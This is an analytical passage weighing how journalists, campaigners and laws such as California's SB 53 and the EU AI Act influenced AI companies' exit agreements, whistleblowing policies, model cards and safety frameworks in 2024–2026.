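Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit papers and told the company he thought the policy was unethical. He expected to lose his units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to OpenAI told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before him. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, at least three other former employees were free of the agreement, either because they had not signed it or because OpenAI had not offered it to them.

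Kokotajlo's refusal to sign complicates the idea of internal momentum because it came in the same month as the discovery that Kwon described. If somebody in the legal department looked at the clause again because a respected researcher had called it unethical, then one of Altman's critics prompted the repair that Altman cited in response to them. The timing is only suggestive. If OpenAI really noticed the problem in February, Kokotajlo cannot have prompted the discovery, though he may have prompted the redrafting. Either way, he became an outside advocate only when he said publicly what leaving without signing had cost him.

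Other former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents. Anyone who had signed was taking a risk, since even acknowledging the agreement breached it. Outsiders had already guessed that a secret agreement existed. A commenter on the forum thread *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA* inferred it from former staff repeatedly declining to answer, but the guess had no visible effect on the company. The documents changed what OpenAI could plausibly say. After the first report, it could still present the problem as a stray provision that it had never used. With the second set of documents, Vox could show who had signed the papers and how representatives had pressed people to accept them.

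Credit for the release cannot be divided between Piper and her sources, because each needed the other. Piper would have had only a rumour without the documents. The sources needed a reporter to check and publish them, and would otherwise have had only private grievances and a legal risk. We can still ask how easily someone else could have taken Piper's place or the sources' place.

Kwon dated the provision to 2019, so it took about five years for anyone to expose it. The wait for another source would probably have been shorter, because safety researchers were leaving unusually fast, with seven departures in six months by Mowshowitz's count. Reporters were easier to replace than sources, because several news organisations were asking why OpenAI's safety staff kept resigning, and most of them would have wanted the documents. The sources therefore probably mattered more than Piper did to whether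 the terms came out at all. Piper may have mattered more to the second stage, because she read through the incorporation papers to the signature page and asked OpenAI to explain it.

### The complaint, the October policy and the court cases

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked developers not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report that members of the group were still complaining about the restrictive exit agreements. Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, applauded OpenAI for promising to change them but said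 that it had "only course-corrected under public pressure". He knew from experience how the company had treated departing employees, but by May he had no access to its drafts, so he could only infer why it changed course.

In July, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The complaint came too late to have caused any of the May changes. It may have partly resulted from them, since former staff could discuss the agreements more safely after the release.

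OpenAI published its Raising Concerns policy, a set of rules for staff who report problems, in October 2024 and updated it in 2026. The case for crediting outsiders is weaker here than for the release. The policy came four months after the letter and three months after the complaint, so the timing does little to show whether the letter, the complaint or ordinary internal work led to it. OpenAI first responded to the letter with a general statement in favour of debate and did not commit to a new process. Whistleblower protection also had some support inside the company. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, called the spirit of the letter sensible, though he strongly opposed letting staff disclose confidential information.

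The most likely effect of the letter and the complaint was to make OpenAI publish its rules, since a company can protect staff who raise concerns without telling the public how. To test this, an analyst would need to compare the October text with any earlier internal version of the policy. If the two matched, outsiders had affected only the policy's publication. If OpenAI had added channels requested in the letter, or changed wording challenged in the complaint, outsiders had probably affected its substance too.

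Later litigation has produced testimony about Altman's honesty but no draft of the exit papers. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in OpenAI's practices. Markov had been a researcher at OpenAI, so he was better placed to know than most of its critics. But by then he worked for its competitor Anthropic, and his declaration supported one side in the lawsuit. If he is right, Altman's statements about fixing the exit papers deserve less weight, but OpenAI's lawyers could still have been redrafting them.

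In May 2026, a jury sided with OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) describes the defence's argument that Musk had supported plans for a for-profit subsidiary and then sued too late. The jury did not need to decide when anyone at OpenAI had started rewriting the exit agreements.

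## Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, 2025

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for staff who want to report that the company is breaking its own safety rules. OpenAI had published a broader policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements, but Anthropic had no such scandal. It did face a campaign asking it to publish a policy, a nonprofit that graded it on the subject, and a California law that was about to take effect. It had also set up an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety rules well before the campaign began. Any of these could explain the decision. The policy's text is useful evidence because it differs from both what the campaign asked for and what the law required.

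### From July to December

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on 30 July 2025. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) named five companies that kept their policies private: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Transparency International.

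AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of the demand. At a minimum, a company should publish its complete policy, including whom it protects, what wrongdoing it covers and how the company investigates reports. Ideally, it would also publish evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports and the share of whistleblowers who later left. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI also lobbied companies in private.

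Before AIWI made its request, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, had asked companies in a July survey whether outsiders could read their whistleblowing policies. Its safety index that summer called for companies to publish the policies, and AIWI cited the index in support of its campaign. A counterfactual without AIWI's campaign must therefore still include the Institute's request.

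Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models* records that the bill had been under deliberation since January and took effect on 1 January 2026, so companies had most of a year to anticipate it.

In November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a new round of survey answers, in which Anthropic said it had a non-public policy and expected "to share more publicly in the near future." The policy it then published is dated 4 December. Transformer reported that publication was imminent, and AIWI confirmed on 18 December that Anthropic had published it.

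The survey answer shows that before December Anthropic was already planning to publish something. But the answer dates from November, when the campaign had been running for three months and the law had been enacted, so either could have prompted the plan. An answer from June would have been strong evidence that Anthropic was acting on its own initiative.

### What SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must give employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report catastrophic dangers, or violations of the law, anonymously to the company. It must also tell these employees about their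 rights, for example by posting a notice in the workplace. It must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

The law does not require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic could have complied with a notice on an office wall and a web form that only staff could open. The closest requirement is in another part of the law, which says a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows it, but a paragraph on reporting channels would probably be enough.

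It is also unclear whether these duties applied to Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition of a large frontier developer. Anthropic seems to have prepared as if it were covered, since in December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance document for SB 53.

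The whistleblowing policy's scope is evidence against SB 53 as the explanation for its content. The policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and keeps it separate from the Compliance Framework. A policy written to satisfy SB 53 would more naturally have covered breaches of the Compliance Framework, since those violate the law.

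The law may still have influenced the date. Anthropic published both documents in the last month before SB 53 took effect, and lawyers checking its reporting channels for January would have had to review the RSP channel too. The law may also have influenced the wording. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that the policy treats raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected from retaliation. That would be an odd claim to make about a purely voluntary document unless Anthropic's lawyers had some statute in mind. AIWI noted that the claim could have various legal bases and planned to ask which one Anthropic meant.

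### What Anthropic published and what it kept private

Under the published policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern Kaplan.

| | The campaign's demand | SB 53 | Anthropic's published policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | The complete policy | No policy required | One policy among several |
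| Subjects covered | All the wrongdoing that staff can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the law | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Who can use it | For the company to define and publish | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, board members and apparently research partners |
| Checks on the system | Published figures on use and outcomes, as an ideal | Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

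Anthropic had a broader private policy that it could have released. It told the Future of Life Institute that this policy covered violations of law, credible safety concerns even when no specific rule was broken, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public. If Anthropic had simply given in to the campaign, it would have published that policy too.

The mismatch weakens the case that the campaign influenced Anthropic, but does not rule it out. Companies under pressure often concede less than their critics want, as OpenAI did over tender offers in 2024, and the RSP policy may have been the easiest one to release. Anthropic's promise to monitor how well the policy works also resembles the campaign's second level, and AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier company to make such a commitment publicly. But Anthropic did not promise to publish the results,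 and it had already shared some information about the system's use in an earlier review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The Future of Life Institute's survey fits the document no better. It asked about a wide range of concerns, so a company trying to improve its grade would have done better to publish a wide-ranging policy. The Institute also assessed transparency separately from quality and drew on survey answers as well as public documents, so a company could probably earn some credit for a policy that no outsider could read. The survey's most likely effect was smaller. It asked any company with a private policy to explain why the policy was private. Anthropic gave no reason but said on record that it would share more, so critics could hold the company to that.

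Anthropic's earlier commitments explain the scope of the policy best. The company had already told the public that employees could anonymously report RSP breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the published policy governs that channel. The 19 November 2024 version of Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments did not mention whistleblowing (Anthropic, 2024). By the time of the November 2025 survey, the page described three channels for safety concerns, including the anonymous one for the RSP. Publishing the rules for that channel was a natural next step. If Anthropic added the description of the channels before 30 July 2025, it had begun to disclose more before the campaign started, so archived copies of the page from that summer would be worth finding.

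The earlier commitments do not explain why Anthropic published the policy in December, since it had long run the channel without releasing the rules. They also do not explain why it published at all, since staff can use a policy that isn't public. Outside pressure is more likely to have affected the date and the decision to publish than the policy's content. Of the outside pressures, the law is more likely to have affected the date, because of the Compliance Framework. The campaign and the Institute are more likely to have affected the decision to publish, because they asked for publication and the law did not require it.

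The publication date does little to show whether the campaign, the signing of SB 53, or both mattered. About 14 months passed between OpenAI's publication in October 2024 and Anthropic's in mid-December 2025, and the campaign was running for the last four and a half. If Anthropic was going to publish on a random day in that period regardless of the campaign, the chance of that day falling after the launch was about one in three. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability that the campaign determined the timing to only about 76%. The same calculation for the signing of SB 53, two and a half months before Anthropic published, gives about 85%. Both figures rest on a single date, and any day after the signing was also after the campaign's launch.

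### The four companies that did not publish

By 18 December, AIWI still counted four of its original targets, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, as not publishing their policies or publishing only fragments of them. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing, but the Institute did not count this as a public whistleblowing policy. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the Institute could not find. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

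The campaign was therefore not enough to make a company publish its policy. On a strict count, it may not have succeeded anywhere, because AIWI had asked for complete policies and called Anthropic's partial. SB 53 was not enough either. Google, Meta and xAI also have large operations in California, and on 27 January 2026, almost four weeks after the law took effect, AIWI still listed all three companies' policies as unpublished.

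The campaign, the law and the survey all reached several companies, so the explanation for why only Anthropic published must include something that set it apart. Anthropic already had a dedicated reporting channel for its safety framework, and it had openly supported SB 53, although it had criticised the whistleblowing provisions of an earlier bill, SB 1047. An internal preference for some transparency could explain both its support for SB 53 and its decision to publish.

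The campaign may still have contributed to Anthropic's decision to publish. Anthropic may have had a policy ready and executives willing to publish it, and needed only a reason to do so that autumn. The refusals at Google DeepMind and Meta are weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have acted without being asked.

Quantifying the comparison doesn't help much. One company in five published under pressure. The probability of necessity is 50% if 10% would have published in the same months without a campaign, and zero if 20% would have. Nobody knows the rate without a campaign, and five companies are too few to estimate even the rate under a campaign, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. A comparison group is also hard to find. The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which AIWI had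 not named as targets, but these are Chinese companies in a different legal system and therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done.

The five targets may not have received the same treatment, either. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He withheld the company's name because he was still trying to work with it privately. Outsiders can see who signed the open call, but not which companies AIWI met or what it said to them.

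### The campaigners' account

AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure," and Koch welcomed the decision in similar terms. Campaigners usually claim credit for results, so their statements here look like good evidence that Anthropic acted on its own initiative.

AIWI did not deny that its own campaign had an influence, because a nonprofit's campaign is neither regulation nor a scandal. In the same article, it described the campaign as context for the news. The part of the claim about regulation is true only of "direct" pressure from regulators, which is how Koch put it. No regulator is known to have told Anthropic to publish, but Newsom had signed a law with whistleblower provisions nine weeks before the date on the policy, and the law took effect two weeks after AIWI's article. The article leaves out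 Koch's word "direct", which makes the claim too strong.

AIWI also had a reason to describe Anthropic's decision as voluntary. It had promised to commend companies that became more transparent, and four of its targets had not yet published their policies. That description made publication look like leadership, and executives at those four companies might have been more reluctant to follow if AIWI had said that Anthropic gave in to a campaign. The statement is therefore only weak evidence against the campaign's influence.

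The gaps in AIWI's knowledge are more informative. Its article lists questions it still had for Anthropic, including how the published policy related to the private ones, which it found confusing, and how far the policy covered research partners. AIWI would probably have known the answers if it had negotiated the terms of the release. It may still have persuaded somebody at Anthropic that publishing was a good idea, but it probably had little part in deciding what to publish.

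### OpenAI's update in January 2026

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had revised its whistleblowing policy. The new version was 13 pages long, up from three in 2024. The Information reported that the update followed "similar steps from Anthropic," and its headline described OpenAI as outdoing Anthropic. Competition between the two companies makes imitation plausible, and the update came 39 days after the date on Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic published its policy because of the campaign and OpenAI then copied Anthropic, the campaign would deserve some credit for both policies.

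The content of OpenAI's policy does not look copied from Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much broader, inviting reports about violations of law or company policy and about serious risks to health or safety. It also includes provisions for the European Union, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which lawyers would have struggled to write from scratch in a few weeks over Christmas. Like Anthropic's policy, it covers breaches of the company's own safety framework, giving breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP, as an example of a safety concern. But OpenAI had already told the Future of Life Institute in the November survey that its existing policy covered such breaches.

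AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found nothing in OpenAI's new policy about monitoring how well the reporting system works, which is Anthropic's most distinctive commitment. A company trying to match or outdo Anthropic would probably have included the one feature that AIWI had publicly praised as a first. Imitation may have affected when OpenAI announced the revision, but it explains little of the text.

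SB 53 is a stronger explanation here than it was for Anthropic. The new policy refers to the law by name and links to the California attorney general's page for whistleblowers. OpenAI was also the only company the Institute for Law & AI could identify as a large frontier developer, and it announced the policy 11 days after the law took effect. These are good reasons to think the law shaped part of the policy. It probably did not shape all of it, because AIWI noticed that the text leaves out several of the law's requirements, including monthly updates to the whistleblower throughout an investigation and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without putting them in the policy.

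AIWI can also claim some credit for the revision. It had assessed the 2024 policy with a group of legal scholars and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. The new version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the assessment arrived. AIWI published this statement although it weakens AIWI's own claim to credit, but could not verify it. As with the exit agreements, a revision already under way can still change after outsiders comment on it.

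Eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations were met, but the list drew on widely used standards, including Transparency International's principles and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which OpenAI has to follow. Competent lawyers working from those standards would have met some of the recommendations without seeing the list.

The new deadlines are hard to trace to a single source. In the November survey, OpenAI said that its policy set no specific timelines for acknowledging reports or giving updates. The January version promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. AIWI had criticised the lack of such commitments. The Institute's survey offered companies a "standard" option of acknowledgement within seven days and updates within 30, which the new policy meets. SB 53 requires monthly updates. Any of the three, or all of them together, could have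 produced the 30-day promise. A draft from before AIWI's assessment would show whether the deadlines were already there, but it could not separate the survey's influence from the law's.

The Information expected the update to pressure other AI companies to follow. Two weeks later, two competitors had published their policies, but AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still had not.

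## Late safety documents from Google and xAI, 2025

In 2025, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI both published safety documents later than critics thought they should. Campaigners pressed both companies, but some of the campaigning came after the documents it might seem to explain, and European and Californian laws took effect in the same period. The order of events rules out some claims that campaigning led to a document, and the documents' wording helps to assess others.

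### The Seoul commitments

Google and xAI both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment, and to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes an exception for information whose release would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a new model's test results, so it was debatable whether Google had broken them.

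TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) wrongly place the AI Seoul Summit in February 2024. The UK government first published the summit's commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May. Google published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The wrong date makes the framework look like a response to promises Google had made three months earlier. Google published it four days before the governments announced the commitments, although it may have been preparing for the summit.

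### Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card

A model card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a model card is "forthcoming" |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that the card is still missing |
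| 16 April | Google publishes a short card |
| 28 April | Google adds the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 1 August | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a card |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro with a card |

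PauseAI, an activist group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, organised the protest and the letter. Google published the first card 75 days before the protest and 135 days before the letter, so both fail the hoop test as explanations for the card's publication. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* says Google published the card "under pressure". This can only be true of earlier pressure, which came mainly from reporters and policy experts.

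There is a stronger case that reporters influenced Google. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* criticised the release before any model card appeared, and Fortune was asking Google about it by 2 April. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company would publish a card when the model reached its production launch. Google then published one while it still called the model a preview, which was earlier than planned if Doshi described the plan accurately.

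There is another explanation for the date. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* records that Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" on the day it published the card, so staff may have treated that step as the launch. Google used the word "forthcoming" in reply to a reporter, so it does not show what the company had planned before anyone asked. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, dates the cards for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 10 and 15 April. Google may have been catching up on paperwork after the criticism, but the list gives the date of each card's latest update, so earlier versions may have existed.

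The reporters probably got Google to publish the first model card earlier, but by little more than two months at most. Google had promised a detailed technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available, and it published one in late June. Without the reporters, it might have waited until then to publish any safety information.

The evidence that critics caused the update of 28 April is weaker. On 17 April, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the model card "meager" and complained that it lacked key safety results. Google added them eleven days later. But in the first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published the day before the article, Google DeepMind had already promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming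 soon", so Bankston's criticism did not give Google the idea, though it may have made Google publish the results sooner.

Criticism may also have changed where the results appeared. Google first described separate reports, published "at regular cadences", but then put the results in the model card. The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) no longer mentioned separate reports. Putting the results in the card answered Bankston's complaint about it, but was also the simplest way to publish them.

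How much time critics could have gained depends on when Google finished its tests. Bankston suggested that Google either had not finished them when it released the model or was holding back the results until a wider release. Pressure could have led Google to publish finished results immediately, but not results from tests that were still running. Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it, but did not say when it had finished the tests for dangerous capabilities.

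### The parliamentarians' letter and Gemini 3

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, could only have affected what Google did after late August. Its signatories demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their work. PauseAI had made the same demands at the June protest.

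Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," and did not promise to change anything. The reply is weak evidence about what the letter achieved, since a company that planned to do what the letter asked might still deny having broken a promise. But it leaves no statement from Google like the one Meta's spokesman made about that company's chatbot rules.

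Gemini 3 Pro is the natural test case. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, reports that the model card leaked early on launch day, so Google had it ready. Eight months earlier, Google had taken 22 days after a model's release to publish its card.

| PauseAI's demand | What Google did before the letter | What Google did with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
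| Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it | Delayed the Gemini 2.5 Pro card because the model was "experimental" | Published a card on release day, although it called the model a preview |
| Set a timetable for safety reports | Promised one technical report per model family | Announced no timetable at the launch |
| Name outside testers and give dates | Left testers unnamed in its Gemini 2.5 Pro reports | Named four in the launch post, without dates |

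Gemini 2.5 Deep Think weakens the case for counting the first row as a success for the letter. Google released this model on 1 August, according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same date and included full results for dangerous capabilities. Google had therefore already published a detailed card on release day four weeks before the letter.

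Deep Think is an imperfect comparison. Google sold it only to subscribers paying $250 a month, whereas anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. Deep Think also came close enough to a danger threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Google added safeguards, which gave the company a reason to explain itself apart from the letter. The letter might still have persuaded Google to extend same-day cards to previews. But Google could already publish on time by August, and the simplest explanation is that it continued to do so.

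This does not rule out influence from PauseAI's protest, 32 days before the Deep Think release, or from the press coverage in April. If the counterfactual removes only the letter, Google probably still publishes a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on release day. If it removes all the criticism since March, that outcome is much less certain, because embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro may be the reason Google stopped releasing models without cards.

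The third row offers the strongest evidence that the letter had an effect. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. TIME later received the letter before publication and questioned Google, which said that it had shared the model with the institute and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers. Google also admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release. It disclosed this before or on the day PauseAI published the letter, in reply to a reporter whose article was about the letter. We cannot separate the effects of TIME's questions and the letter because both reached Google together, but TIME would probably not have been asking without the letter.

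In November, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) repeated the names in Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. They wrote that the UK institute had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had assessed the model. Google had little reason to hide the names after giving them to TIME in August, so that disclosure may have made the November one easier. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the findings of "third party evaluator(s)" without naming them, and the blogger thezvi complained about the same omission in Google's safety documents.

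Early access for the institute matters more than the names, because testers who see a model before its release can still influence whether and how the company releases it. This access also looks like a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, so 2.5 Pro may have been an exception. Google and the institute were also planning to work more closely. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a research agreement on 11 December, 23 days after the launch, and the two had presumably been negotiating it for some time. The parliamentarians may have strengthened the institute's negotiating position, but no published evidence shows that they did.

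### Matching words to their source

A later document that contains what a critic demanded is smoking-gun evidence of the critic's influence only if the company was unlikely to write the same thing for another reason. PauseAI's third demand repeated a promise Google had already made in Seoul, to explain how governments take part in its risk assessments, and PauseAI quoted that promise in its letter. If Google names a government tester, it may be responding to PauseAI or belatedly keeping its promise. Meeting a demand that repeats an existing commitment is therefore weak evidence of the critic's influence, although such a demand may be more persuasive than a new one.

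Legal terms in a safety document are better evidence of what influenced it, because companies rarely use them by accident. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to produce a written framework and a report on each model's risks. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaching these duties until August 2026, and developers had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

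Google had agreed to sign the code, and its language changed that autumn. In the Deep Think card of 1 August, it wrote that its framework dealt with severe harm from its models' "powerful capabilities". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it wrote "high-impact capabilities", the term that the AI Act uses to define models with "systemic risk". The report mostly calls these risks "severe", but it also mentions Google's "systemic risk assessment" and "risk acceptance criteria", which the code requires signatories to define.

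The model card is evidence for the same explanation. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises more information than in earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses, so that other developers can build on the model responsibly. The code's transparency chapter calls for companies to document all three, while PauseAI had asked for none of them.

Suppose Google had a 40% chance of adopting "high-impact capabilities" if its staff were revising the text with European law in mind, and a 2% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio would be 20, enough to raise the probability of a legal influence from 50% to 95%. "Systemic risk" and "risk acceptance criteria" add little further evidence, because one lawyer consulting the code could have added all three terms at the same time.

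Google could also have picked up the terms indirectly. By 18 November, METR's (2025) outline framework for companies had a heading for "risk acceptance determination", and anyone could copy from it. As such templates spread, a company's use of legal wording becomes weaker evidence that it was responding to the law itself.

European law also helps to explain why Google was ready on release day. The code normally requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it puts the model on the market. Google therefore had to finish most of the work by 18 November, whatever PauseAI did. The law does not explain why Google publicly named the model's testers, because the company could have given the names to the AI Office privately. The case for PauseAI's influence is strongest on this small point.

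### xAI's missed deadline

xAI had published a draft of its framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed the deadline, and The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported this in May. On 31 July, xAI said that it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code. The EU's duties began two days later, and the final framework appeared on 20 August.

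xAI's policy is an unusually clear case of internal momentum because anyone could read the company's draft. At OpenAI, outsiders had only executives' word that staff were already repairing the exit papers. But xAI missed its deadline, so an analyst who found the draft in April would have predicted publication by 10 May and been wrong by more than three months. A schedule is good evidence of what a company intended to do, but only its record of meeting such schedules can show when it would probably have acted.

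The timing of xAI's framework suggests that the law influenced it more than The Midas Project's report did. xAI published the framework 102 days after its deadline and 20 days after saying it would sign the code. If xAI had been finishing the framework at its own pace and was equally likely to publish on any of the 102 days, the chance of publication in the last 20 was about 20%. If the code determined the date, that chance might be 80%. Starting from even odds, this gives an 80% probability that the code determined the date. If the report had been enough on its own, the framework should have appeared in May or June, while the missed deadline was still news.

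Several things should make an analyst less confident in that figure. Grok 4, xAI's flagship model, came out in July without a safety report, and TIME later listed it among the industry's apparent breaches of its commitments. Criticism of that release was building at the same time and fits an August date as well as the law does. The legal deadline also put less pressure on xAI than it appears to. xAI faced no fines for another year, and because Grok 4 was on the market before 2 August, the company had until 2027 to make it comply. The duties would apply sooner to xAI's next model, so the company still had a reason to prepare.

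xAI also chose its obligations. Signing the code was voluntary, and the company signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation. A developer that objected to writing a framework would hardly have picked the chapter that demands one. The decision to sign may therefore have had the same cause as the decision to publish, which was that xAI already intended to have a framework and had most of one written.

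The Midas Project more plausibly influenced xAI's decision to publish its framework than when xAI finished it, which the law probably did more to determine. The code requires signatories to give their framework to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. xAI had a further reason to publish because it had promised in Seoul to do so. By reporting the missed deadline, The Midas Project made it harder for xAI to give the AI Office a finished framework and leave the public with a draft.

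The wording of xAI's documents can provide little evidence that The Midas Project influenced the company, because a complaint that a document is late contains no wording to copy. European terms that appear in the August framework but not in the February draft would be evidence that the law influenced xAI. Terms that appear in both cannot be due to xAI's decision in July to sign the code.

### When other companies updated their frameworks

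Companies that faced different critics often updated their frameworks at about the same time, which suggests that they were responding to a shared deadline.

| Date | Framework | Nearest shared deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google, version 2.0 | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| February 2025 | xAI, draft | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Mid-April 2025 | OpenAI, updated Preparedness Framework | None |
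| 20 August 2025 | xAI, final version | EU duties, 2 August 2025 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google, version 3.0 | EU duties, 2 August 2025 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | California's SB 53, 1 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | xAI, new version | California's SB 53, 1 January 2026 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google, version 3.1 | None |

The pattern is suggestive, but developers revise these documents so often that some updates will fall near a deadline by chance. Google's version 3.0 also came 24 days after the parliamentarians' letter, so timing alone would point to PauseAI's influence more than the EU's. The changes Google describes in the Gemini 3 Pro report suggest otherwise, because they concern how it assesses severe harm and how early it acts, and PauseAI had demanded neither. A company of Google's size would also struggle to rewrite its framework in 24 days.

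xAI's framework of December 2025 contains the plainest textual evidence in either case, a statement that the framework complies with California law. No campaign needs to have asked for that sentence, and xAI would have had no reason to write it without SB 53's duty to publish a framework. The sentence alone does not show how much the law changed. xAI could have added it to the August text and altered little else, in which case California gained a statement of compliance and a document that xAI would find harder to withdraw. Any commitments that first appear in the December version are the ones for which the law could deserve credit.

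## OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control, 2025

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the company. Campaigners had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and OpenAI credited its talks with both offices for the change. The claim that the campaign changed OpenAI's decision therefore requires that campaigners influenced the attorneys general and that the attorneys general influenced OpenAI. The evidence is much stronger for the second step than for the first.

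### The plan and the settlement

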